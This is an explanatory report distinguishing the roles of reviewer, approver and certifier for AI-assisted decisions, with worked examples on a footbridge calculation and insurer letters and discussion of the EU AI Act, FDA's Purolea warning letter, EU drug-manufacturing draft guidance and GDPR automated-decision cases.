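# Review, approval and certification: levels of human responsibility for AI-assisted decisions

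## What is the difference between reviewing, approving and certifying?

Reviewing, approving and certifying are three ways for a person to take responsibility for work that an AI system did or helped to do. A reviewer can stop the work. An approver lets it go forward and is accountable for that decision. A certifier tells an outsider, such as a court or a building authority, that something about the work is true. Office workers call all three "signing off", and a single signature on a form can stand for any of them.

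In an AI-assisted decision, software drafts, scores or recommends something and people then act on the result. For example, a model scores an insurance claim and a clerk pays or refuses it, or a language model drafts a court filing and a lawyer files it. The model is usually only one part of the system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI-enabled system" as any software with at least one AI component, and notes that such systems also depend on data feeds, outside services and ordinary code that can change how the whole system behaves. Here, a pipeline is a chain of automated steps, at least one of them performed by AI, that turns inputs into an output someone will act on. The person at the end of the chain sees only the output, so they can't tell from it whether a wrong figure came from the model or from a stale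 database three steps earlier.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility is a duty to do something, such as checking figures or keeping a log, and a person can have it before anything has happened. Accountability means having to explain oneself to someone who can judge. Liability means facing legal consequences, such as damages or a fine. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* calls the three terms "closely related yet different", though its definitions vary slightly from these. For example, it allows "responsibility" to mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome, which is looser than a duty.

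Accountability is the most useful of the three here, and its standard definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify what he or she did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

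Under this definition, publishing documents on a website is not enough for accountability, because no particular forum must read them and ask about them. Reporting to somebody who can do nothing about it is not enough either. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely supplying information, though nobody has to impose them in a given case, and they can be as informal as a ruined reputation. He also separates accountability from control, which is power over what happens and can work in advance, through orders or money. Accountability works mainly after the fact, through explanation.

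That last distinction matters a good deal for AI outputs. A stop button gives a person control, but the person is accountable for using it or not using it only if someone can later ask them why.

In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens adds that people use the word in two senses, for a virtue and for a mechanism. A company that praises its staff for "taking accountability" means the virtue. To find the mechanism, one has to ask who the forum is. Bovens also observes that French, German, Japanese and other languages have no exact equivalent and do not separate accountability from responsibility, so a multinational firm could easily lose the distinction when translating its English policy into German.

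Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but the definition works just as well for a private firm or a licensed professional.

### The three roles

A reviewer can stop an output or send it back, but the output may not need the reviewer's consent to go forward. An approver makes the decision that lets the output go forward and is accountable for that step. A certifier states to a third party that something about the output is true, so that the third party can rely on it.

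| | Reviewer | Approver | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power held | Stops an output or sends it back | Lets an output go forward, or withholds consent | Makes a statement to an outsider, or refuses to make it |
| Default rule (what happens if the person does nothing) | The output usually proceeds | The output waits | The outsider receives no statement, whatever happens to the output |
| What the person must know | Enough to recognise a fault in the material at hand | Which checks took place, what they left open, and what the output is for | Whether the particular statement is true, and on what evidence |
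| To whom the person answers | Whoever assigned the check, usually inside the organisation | Management, and often the client or a regulator | The outsider who relied on the statement, and a licensing body or court |
| What follows if the person is wrong | A fault slips through; correction or discipline at work | The person must justify the release; discipline, a recall, claims against the organisation | A false statement is in the world; possible loss of licence, penalties or claims |

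The bottom rows give typical cases, since the actual consequences depend on the contract and local law. The default rule is the quickest way to find out which role someone holds. If the person fell ill for a week, they were reviewing if outputs kept going out, and approving, whatever their job title, if outputs piled up.

The test works less well for certifiers, because the important thing is what their statement claims. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish between testing a system and auditing it. Testing produces observations about how a system behaved under certain conditions, while an auditor has to judge whether the evidence is adequate for a specific claim and state the scope and limits of that judgement. A certifier is in much the same position as an auditor. "The bridge is safe" is almost impossible to certify responsibly, but someone can check the claim that "the main beams can carry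 the crowd load in the design brief".

### One error in a footbridge

In an invented example, an engineering firm designs a footbridge 20 metres long, with a deck 2 metres wide resting on two identical steel beams. An AI pipeline reads the client's brief, identifies the loads, runs the strength calculations and drafts a report. A checker can stop the report, a project lead releases it to the client, and a licensed engineer seals it for the building authority.

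The brief calls for a deck that can hold a dense crowd, at 5 kilonewtons per square metre, or roughly 500 kilograms on every square metre. Each beam supports a strip of deck one metre wide, so the crowd puts 5 kilonewtons on each metre of beam. The beam itself and its share of the deck add another 2. For a beam resting on a support at either end, the largest bending moment, which measures the bending effect of the load, is

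M = wL²/8

where w is the load per metre and L the length. With w = 7 and L = 20, the moment is 350 kilonewton-metres. Suppose that the chosen beam can withstand 300. It is too weak, and the firm needs a bigger one. (The sums leave out the safety factors that real building codes add.)

The step that reads the brief uses a load of 3 kilonewtons per square metre instead of 5, because a table of loads for office floors sits in the same folder. The arithmetic after that is correct, but the wrong input reduces the load per metre from 7 to 5 and gives a moment of 250, so the report shows the beam passing with a sixth of its strength to spare.

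Under the firm's procedure, the report goes to the project lead after two working days unless the checker stops it. The checker recalculates the moment, also gets 250, and lets the two days pass. The checker later has to explain to the head of the design office why nobody compared the load in the report with the load in the brief, when both were in the folder. The checker had no say in sending the report to the client, so does not have to explain that decision. If the firm asked only for a check of the arithmetic, the checker did the job properly, and whoever thought that check was enough has to explain why.

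For the project lead, the default is the opposite, and the report stays in the firm until the lead releases it. Nobody expects the lead to redo the beam calculation, but the firm and the client can expect the lead to explain why the report seemed fit to release, including what the check covered. "The checker raised nothing" is a poor explanation under this procedure, because the checker's silence could mean either that they studied the report for two days and found no problems or that they never opened it.

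By sealing the report, the engineer tells the building authority that the beams can carry the required load. That statement is false, and the authority relies on it to grant a permit. The engineer answers to the authority and the licensing board, and sealing the report is a legal act with its own consequences. A colleague's earlier check does little to help the engineer, because the authority relied on the engineer's word and may never have heard of the colleague.

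Changing one step at a time shows how far the duties come apart:

- The checker notices the 3 and stops the report. There is a faulty draft, and neither the lead nor the engineer has anything to answer for.
- The checker notices it and objects, and the lead releases the report anyway. The checker did what the role required. The lead now has to justify overruling a specific, correct warning.
- Nobody notices until the engineer sits down to seal the report, and the engineer refuses. The authority never receives a false statement, but the client already has a wrong report, and the lead still has to answer for sending it.

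The firm may have to answer as well. Outsiders often cannot work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One remedy is to hold the organisation itself to account. Another is to start at the top and let superiors sort out the blame below them. Bovens finds it morally more adequate to judge each individual on his or her actual contribution, as disciplinary tribunals do with doctors, but that only works if someone can reconstruct the contributions. In the footbridge case, this means knowing who held which role and what each of them was supposed to look at. The pipeline made the original mistake, but a forum cannot question a pipeline, so it questions the people and the firm that used it.

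### The distinction in existing rules

American drug regulation has required signers to distinguish these meanings since 1997. Under title 21, section 11.50 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Signature manifestations*, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". The same details must appear on any screen display or printout of the record.

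In *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the US Food and Drug Administration explained why its rule requires people to state explicitly what their electronic signatures mean. On paper, the meaning of a signature is usually plain from the context or from a printed phrase such as "approved by" or "reviewed by". A signature made of a code and a password loses that context. The agency applied the requirement to every signed electronic record under the rule, including records that no other regulation requires anyone to sign.

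One commenter objected that none of this would prevent inaccurate entries. FDA replied that the purpose was instead to document who signed, when, and in what sense, so that individual responsibility would be on record. A label that reads "approved by" identifies who gave the approval, but not how carefully that person looked.

Several of the agency's other answers show how seriously it took the separation:

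- One commenter wanted supervisors to be able to remove a subordinate's signature and put their own in its place. FDA called this falsification. A supervisor may add a signature to endorse the subordinate's work, but the first one stays.
- Someone who signs on behalf of a colleague must use his or her own name and note the fact, in the manner of "X for Y".
- Another commenter asked for a provision on the accountability of companies. FDA declined, on the ground that individuals apply signatures and companies do not.

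The agency was less careful to distinguish responsibility from liability. The draft rule called for written policies that would hold people "accountable and liable" for what they did under their electronic signatures. Commenters preferred "responsible" to "liable", and FDA made the change but remarked that the two words are generally synonymous. The OECD defines them differently. Section 11.50 lists four meanings of a signature as examples, but it doesn't define them or include certification. A drug company has to decide for itself what its reviewers look at, and it can go further than the rule by recording the type of decision with each approval.

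International standards for conformity assessment, which means showing that a product or service meets set requirements, contain a similar sequence of review, decision and statement. NIST's *Attestation*, an entry in a forensic-science lexicon from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduces an older definition of the term as "an assertion, based on a decision following review", that something meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which revised the standard vocabulary, added "decision" as a separate term and named all three steps in the heading of the relevant chapter. The match with reviewer, approver and certifier is close but imperfect, because the standard describes activities without specifying whether different people carry them out. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, includes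 a note from the 2020 standard that the assurance an attestation gives does not by itself amount to a contractual or other legal guarantee. Any legal consequences for a certifier come from another source, such as a licensing law.

### Other fields, other meanings

Anyone who applies these definitions to a particular profession should first check how it uses the words. The risk of confusion is clearest in accounting. Course material by Surgent (2026), a training company for accountants, compares the services short of an audit that an American accountant can perform on a company's financial statements. In a preparation or a compilation, the accountant helps to put the statements together and gives no assurance about them. In a review, the accountant obtains "limited" assurance that they contain no material misstatement, though the slides note that "limited" is not defined. According to the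 US Government Accountability Office's *Reviews of Financial Statements*, the accountant's report on a review must describe the work as substantially less in scope than an audit and must disclaim any opinion on the statements as a whole.

An accountant who "reviews" financial statements in this sense makes a hedged statement that outsiders such as lenders can rely on, which this report calls certifying. A finance director who asks an outside accountant to "review" accounts drafted by AI may want someone to look for mistakes, or may want a formal engagement that ends with a report.

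"Certification" has a different meaning in conformity assessment. Gaia-X's *Certification* quotes that field's vocabulary, which defines certification as attestation by a third party, meaning a body independent of both the supplier and the users. A certifier as defined above makes a statement to a third party and may work for the supplier. If the footbridge engineer works for the design firm, a standards expert would call the engineer's statement a first-party declaration and would object to the word "certification", even though the authority relies on the statement. Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, notes that "third party" in conformity assessment has nothing to do with contracts.

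Programmers mix the roles of reviewer and approver. A developer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read before it takes effect. Programmers call this reading "code review" and the person who does it a reviewer. But many teams set up their platform so that nobody can merge the change until a colleague clicks "approve", which makes the reviewer an approver. In *Where Accountability Lives*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Farrag and Saber (2026) point out that the platform records only that someone with authority performed an action called approval, not what that person understood.

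One person can also hold all three roles. A self-employed engineer might check the pipeline's calculations, send the report to the client and seal it for the authority. The duties remain distinct, and a client and a licensing board would still ask that engineer different questions. But no one else checks the work, so if the engineer overlooks the 3 once, the same misreading passes through every stage.

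"Human in the loop" is probably the most common phrase for these roles, but it does little to distinguish them. Governance frameworks commonly place people in, over or out of the loop, on a single scale from close involvement to none. Farrag and Saber studied the documentation of four AI coding tools and found a case that does not fit this scale. One vendor describes a product in which an AI agent approves changes below a risk threshold that a person set once, so a check is compulsory but no person performs it. Farrag and Saber conclude that whether a system requires a check and whether a human performs it are separate questions.

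Even if the answer to both questions is yes, the person's role is still unclear. The checker, the project lead and the engineer at the bridge firm are all humans in the loop. If the firm tells a town council only that "a human is in the loop", the council can't tell whether the firm holds the report until that person responds or sends it out after two days regardless. Nor can it tell who that person would have to answer to if a beam were too weak.

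## What does the power to halt an automated output require?

To halt an output, a person has to get to it before it takes effect. Their chance of doing so depends first on what happens if nobody acts. At a gate, the output waits until somebody releases it. With an objection window, it goes out after a set time unless somebody stops it. At the footbridge firm, the checker had an objection window of two working days, while the project lead kept a gate.

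An output can't go out until an approver accepts it, whereas a reviewer often has only a limited time to stop it. Since both can halt an output, it is fair to compare the roles by putting the same person in each and counting the mistakes that get out.

### The same reader under two default rules

Suppose an insurer's pipeline writes 1,000 letters to customers, and 20 of them are wrong. An employee has time to read a random 30 per cent of the letters and notices 60 per cent of the errors in what she reads. Her 300 letters contain 6 errors on average, and she catches 3.6 of them. (She never stops a correct letter, which is generous to her.)

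| | Objection window | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Letters she reads | 300 | 300 |
| Errors she catches | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Errors that go out | 16.4 | 2.4 |
| Letters left waiting | 0 | 700, of which 14 are wrong |
| Share of wrong letters among those that go out | 1.6% | 0.8% |

She does exactly the same work in both columns. In general, with N letters, a share e of them wrong, a share s that she reads and a share c of errors that she catches, the number of errors that go out is

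window: Ne(1 − sc)

gate: Nes(1 − c)

The difference is Ne(1 − s), which is 14 errors here. It does not depend on c, so the gate's advantage comes entirely from the letters that nobody has read and would be the same however skilled the reader was. Training her to catch 80 per cent would prevent 1.2 more errors under either rule.

The gate delays 700 letters, of which 686 are fine. That is 49 needless delays for each error it holds back. The insurer should probably accept those delays if the letters refuse cancer treatment, but probably not if they announce new office hours.

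Holding the letters doesn't correct them, though. If a manager wants the backlog gone by Friday and the employee releases all 700 letters unread, the 14 errors go out too, and the total is 16.4 again. The gate then has the same effect as an objection window but takes more work. Whether a gate is worth having therefore depends on whether anyone has time to read the letters before releasing them.

Choosing more carefully which letters she checks helps more than the type of rule might suggest. If software directs her to the riskiest 300 letters, and those contain 15 of the 20 errors, she catches 9, and 11 errors get through the window instead of 16.4.

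### What the person needs

The figures depend on the employee being able to stop a letter once she has spotted a mistake, and wanting to. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively, by which they mean well enough to reduce the risks it creates. They call these conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

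Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much of it someone needs varies. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while staff using software to assess university applications may only need to be able to disregard its result. A stop button doesn't work if it is broken or if the organisation routinely ignores whoever presses it. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options" and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive, such as a button that stops an entire production line. An objection window can also close too early. If letters go out at midnight and the person reviewing them starts work at nine, she can no longer stop them.

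Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. A reader who sees only the finished letter can correct its grammar but not much else. She needs the claim file to notice that the customer is owed £400 rather than £40.

The third condition, self-control, is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a person's attention would normally drift. Lack of sleep has the same effect. Reflexes still count as self-control on their account, so someone who hits the button milliseconds before a robot strikes a colleague is overseeing the robot effectively. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations without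 enough checking, can damage self-control as well as knowledge, because people who watch a reliable system become careless.

Finally, the person has to want to do the job. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees an admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, but makes the outcome worse. Conflicting duties are a more ordinary problem. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates may be reluctant to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies research on satisfying work to the overseer's job, and argues that designing the job this way makes good intentions more likely but may not stop people who have bad ones.

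These conditions are a definition, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough, since that differs between a robot and an admissions office. The list still helps to find out why a halt doesn't work. If the employee at the insurer catches only 60 per cent of errors, the cause may be a missing claim file or afternoon fatigue, which have different remedies. If the stop button doesn't work, all 20 errors go out no matter how many she catches.

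### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns much of this into law for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and for border control. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively and so prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 14(4), the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

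- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", so a provider may not have to supply every item. Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven because it combines a concrete requirement for a stop button with a vague one for understanding. It covers power, knowledge and self-control, but has little on intentions, since the law regulates what people do. They also point out that it omits the system's inputs. That would have been a serious gap at the footbridge firm, where the calculation was correct but the load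 entered was wrong.

The list describes abilities. It doesn't require anyone to look at each output or specify whether to use a gate or a window, but it does presuppose that there is still time to act. A "reverse" button, for example, doesn't make it possible to reverse a payment that has already left the country. Royce Priem made a similar argument in a comment on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 thread on a forum hosted by the European Commission. He argued that the powers to override and to stop assume an open "intervention window", and that a log of overrides doesn't prove the window was open when the person acted. His comment is one user's opinion and not official guidance, but it follows from the wording of the list.

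Article 14(5) does require human approval before action for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks a face out of a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, fields where such systems are especially attractive.

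It matters that the two people review separately. If each independently catches 60 per cent of errors, both miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. For the insurer's 300 letters, a second reader would reduce the errors that go out from 2.4 to about 1. If the second reader simply agrees with the first one's decisions, the figure stays at 2.4.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Even if the provider builds a stop button that works, it may not be used when it should be if the deployer gives it to a trainee who is reprimanded for every delay.

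These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

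### How a screen can tilt the choice

A person with the power to reject an automated output can still find it easier to accept it. A British immigration tool is a good example, though people often describe its details slightly inaccurately.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend the next enforcement step in a person's case, such as preparing to remove them from the country. IPIC follows fixed rules and doesn't use machine learning, but the official using it faces the same choice as someone who checks an AI's recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International (2025) described the tool in a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The complaint relied on training manuals that the Home Office had released with many passages blacked out.

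According to these manuals, an official can accept a recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. Accepting requires no explanation. To reject a recommendation, the official must pick a reason from a drop-down menu and update other Home Office systems so that the tool doesn't recommend the same step again. A written explanation is optional. Putting a recommendation on hold also requires a reason from a menu.

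In removal cases, officials have 20 days to change a rejection but only 5 days to change an acceptance. The manual for handling failed EU Settlement Scheme applicants includes an instruction to review the data before changing a decision, but no such instruction for the first decision. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* calls such features "design nudges" that encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

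The Home Office reasonably explains the menu by saying that reasons for rejection help it find faults in the rules and the data. It also said, in a freedom-of-information case that the ICO decided in November 2024, that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject. It maintains that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the recommended step, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. Privacy International disputes how much protection this gives, and argues that the recommendation has a clear causal link to what later happens to the person.

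The regulator's own advice could produce a similar imbalance. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, tells organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why. An organisation that did only this would learn nothing about the decisions its reviewers accepted. The toolkit also recommends the better practice of logging human review decisions more broadly, including what the reviewer considered. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after an override may let a bad output stand because they can't think of a good enough reason for rejecting it. Asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their acceptances too would make the effort of accepting and overriding more equal, while keeping the information about faults.

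It is hard to judge how much difference a menu makes without knowing how often officials reject recommendations and how many of the accepted ones were wrong. But even a mild effect matters at a gate, and IPIC is formally a gate, since its recommendations wait for an official to decide. Suppose the employee at the insurer also had to fill in a form for each rejection, and let through a quarter of the errors she noticed to avoid the form. Her effective catch rate would fall from 60 to 45 per cent. Under a window, the number of errors sent out would rise from 16.4 to 17.3, which hardly anyone would notice. At a gate, it would rise from 2.4 to 3.3, an increase of more than a third.

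IPIC still appears to be in use. UA.News' *ORG says UK Home Office secretly uses AI* lists it among the ministry's current tools. That article relays a Guardian article about a report by the Open Rights Group, another campaign group. The Home Office responded that AI does not replace human decisions. The manuals for removal cases date from early 2023, so the rejection screen may have changed since.

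### Stopping one output and stopping the system

The AI Act lists the power to override an output separately from the power to halt the system, and the two require different knowledge. An employee needs to find only one mistake to stop an automated letter, but whoever switches off the system needs to know that mistakes are happening too often and have the authority to accept the disruption.

Suppose a software update triples the errors from 20 to 60 per 1,000 letters. The employee still catches the same share of them, so she now stops 10.8 wrong letters on average instead of 3.6. Under an objection window, the insurer still sends the other 49.2, up from 16.4 before the update.

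Someone has to add up the stops to see this. If errors occur independently at the normal rate, she would catch 7 or more in about one batch out of 14, so a single batch like that could be bad luck. She would catch 11 or more in fewer than one batch out of 500. An insurer could decide in advance that 11 stops in one batch lead to a pause, so that a junior employee wouldn't have to argue for it.

Pausing a pipeline also requires a fallback. The ICO suggests that organisations have one for when reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the whole system, and agree how long they will use it while developers fix the fault. The fallback could be a return to manual work. Letters can usually wait a day, but a hospital that switches off its emergency triage software needs nurses ready to triage patients immediately.

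Giving someone only the power to stop a whole batch is also a mistake. If an employee can stop one bad letter only by stopping all 1,000, she will probably let it go out.

### Is the person responsible for everything that passes?

A person who could have stopped an output may not be responsible for it on that basis alone, even if one click would have prevented the harm.

Sterz and colleagues reject this. They hold that a person is morally responsible for something only if he or she had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control with regard to it. A stop button gives a person at most causal power. They add that their definition isn't a model for the law, where the meaning of responsibility varies from one area to another.

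People in the overseer's position seem to take a similar view. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. Because this is evidence about how people perceive their part in an accident, which they have an obvious motive to see as small, it can't settle whether they were responsible.

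Taken literally, Sterz and colleagues' definition also implies that a reviewer who never opens a file isn't responsible for any errors, because she doesn't know about them. Asking whether she had a duty to look avoids this problem. If the employee was supposed to read a letter, and had the time and the claim file but didn't read it, she is responsible for that failure, and her ignorance is part of what she is blamed for.

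Of the 16.4 errors that go out under the objection window, 2.4 were in letters the employee read. She can fairly be asked why she missed them, though they may have been hard to see. The other 14 were in letters she never opened, and who has to explain them depends on her instructions. If the insurer told her to read a random 300, she did what it asked, and the manager who decided that 300 was enough has to explain them. If it told her to read all 1,000 and she could have done so, she has to explain them. If it told her to read all 1,000 in an afternoon, the manager gave her a duty that no one could carry out, even with a stop button.

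More than one person can be responsible for the same error, as Sterz and colleagues acknowledge. A manager who knew about the update, could have paused the pipeline and chose not to would share responsibility with an employee who ignored her 300 letters. But if the employee is only told to "monitor the output and intervene where necessary", each of them can claim, after a wrong letter goes out, that reading it was the other's job.

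## What is an approver accountable for?

A letter goes out on the approver's decision, so if the letter is wrong, the approver can't say it was someone else's responsibility. The approver has to be able to explain the check, as a reviewer would, and also give reasons for the decision.

Having good reasons for an approval is different from being right about it. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 test procedures for a laboratory, and 95 are sound. A manager who approves them all unread is right 95 times, but if a customer asks why she approved a particular one, she can only answer that the software wrote it. A colleague who compares every draft with the equipment manuals and misses one subtle error has a reason for each approval, including the bad one. His boss can examine that reason and ask, for example, whether he used an outdated manual.

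An approver's reasons for approving can rest on other people's work. At the footbridge firm, the project lead would have a good reason to release the report if the firm had asked the checker to compare the load with the client's brief and the checker reported having done so. An approver who relies on software output that nobody has checked is in a much weaker position, as the case of a small American drug company shows.

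### The Purolea case

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including some labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected the plant in October 2025. They found insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and learned that the firm had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April 2026, describes these violations and has a separate passage on AI.

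The firm told the investigators that it had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents wrote its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, the templates for making each batch. The investigators also pointed out that the firm had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process would reliably produce drugs of the right quality. According to FDA, the owner replied that she hadn't known the law required this because the AI agent never told her.

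FDA cited a breach of title 21, section 211.22(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations. Paragraph (c) of eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* makes a drug firm's quality control unit responsible for "approving or rejecting all procedures or specifications" that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It doesn't mention AI, and it applies no matter who wrote the draft. FDA told Purolea that a firm using AI to help create documents must review them for accuracy and compliance with manufacturing rules, and that failing to do so violates 211.22(c). The firm was free to let software write the drafts, but it broke the rule by adopting them before anyone had reviewed them. Adopting a human consultant's drafts without review would presumably also have broken it.

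A later check is unlikely to make up for a missing approval at this stage. The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* also requires the quality unit to review and approve each batch's production records before release, to determine whether the batch complied with the approved written procedures. If a procedure leaves out a necessary microbe test, a batch made without that test still complies. The footbridge checker had the same problem when the arithmetic was correct but the load was wrong. Purolea's quality unit also failed at this second stage, because it didn't make sure anyone reviewed batch records before release.

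Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for work such as writing procedures, FDA requires an authorised human from the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations" from the AI agent.

BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* describes the letter as apparently the first to explicitly address AI in drug manufacturing. James Boiani, a lawyer who specialises in FDA matters, told BioSpace he still considers it a traditional enforcement action, because the agency has often seen quality units fail to oversee production. That seems right, because the letter applies an existing rule about who must approve documents to those written with AI.

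It is less clear how thorough the clearance has to be. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, said that an "expert" from the quality unit must clear AI output before anyone acts on it. The letter specifies only an "authorized" person, who may not be an expert. The article also points out that the phrase "any output" leaves no obvious room for lighter review of more reliable tools. Quality staff who could be held responsible for violations then have little incentive to review less, even if a tool has performed well for years.

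BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) suggests matching the effort to the risk, so that a master production record gets much more scrutiny than an internal training outline. For important documents, it recommends that:

- staff collect the approved source material before reviewing the AI's draft
- an expert checks the draft against those sources and against how the site actually makes the drug
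- the quality unit then approves it as it would any other document
- the firm keeps the sources, evidence of the checks, the changes and the approval history

This advice comes from two industry authors, and FDA may expect something different. But a quality manager who followed it could explain two years later why she approved a specification, which Purolea's owner could not do.

### What the EU's draft rules add

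European inspectors are working with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates, on EU guidance for AI in drug manufacturing. The consultation draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, is stricter than FDA's letter on one point. It states that generative AI, including large language models, "should not be used" in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Purolea's specifications would arguably fall into that category, and if so, human clearance wouldn't have been enough.

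The draft allows generative AI in non-critical applications if qualified and trained staff are always responsible for ensuring that its outputs suit their intended use. It calls this "human-in-the-loop".

The term also appears in the discussion of other models, such as one that sorts tablets into good and defective. If a model only provides input to a human decision and the company has tested it less thoroughly for that reason, the company must state the operator's responsibility in its description of the model's purpose. It should also monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process" and keep records. Depending on the risk and how well the company tested the model, the operator may have to review or test every output.

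In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a trade in which a company can test the model less if it also checks the human reviewer. He expects companies to find this difficult because most have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified manufacturing deviations (departures from procedure) by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked plausible. After a few months, a periodic review found that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high risk. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When familiar words such as "sterile" were missing, the tool gave a low or medium rating, and some of those deviations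 should have been rated high.

The approvers could easily miss this. If a tenth of deviations are normally high risk, five in a row without a high rating will occur by chance 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and forty in a row only 1.5 per cent of the time. A run of forty is therefore good grounds for suspicion, but an approver who sees the deviations one at a time over several months may never count them.

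Blaming the approvers for the whole failure would be unfair if their job was to judge single deviations. Somebody had also let the tool run at a site it wasn't trained for, apparently without a formal decision. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site, so that decision now has an approver too.

None of this is in force. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments on the draft. In February 2026 it expected to publish the final version by the end of the year (EMA, 2026), but by June it expected to do so in early 2027 (EMA, *Final Minutes*, 2026). The agency is also reconsidering the ban on generative AI in critical applications (GMP Publishing, *Annex 22*), and held an expert workshop on this and other questions on 30 June and 1 July. Bhandari's column of 4 November still describes the text as a consultation draft.

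### When the law treats the human as the decision-maker

Drug regulators ask whether the right person approved an output, whereas the test in data-protection law is whether the approver or the system actually made the decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Organisations may be tempted to avoid these restrictions by having an employee click "approve" on every result.

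European data-protection authorities' guidelines on automated decision-making, revised in 2018, require human oversight to be meaningful and not just a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the system's results without any actual influence on them does not provide meaningful oversight.

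The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning on 4 April 2023 in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that staff at its Kraków office had investigated. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown the human involvement to be much more than a symbolic act, partly because the drivers had had no chance to put their side to the staff. In the Ola case, the court treated the company's use of fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles as automated decision-making that Ola had to explain to drivers. A company in Uber's position needs evidence of what the people involved in a decision did, because their involvement alone isn't enough.

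In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice had to decide whether calculating a credit score counts as making a decision. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it gave only general information and argued that it only supplied scores, while the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

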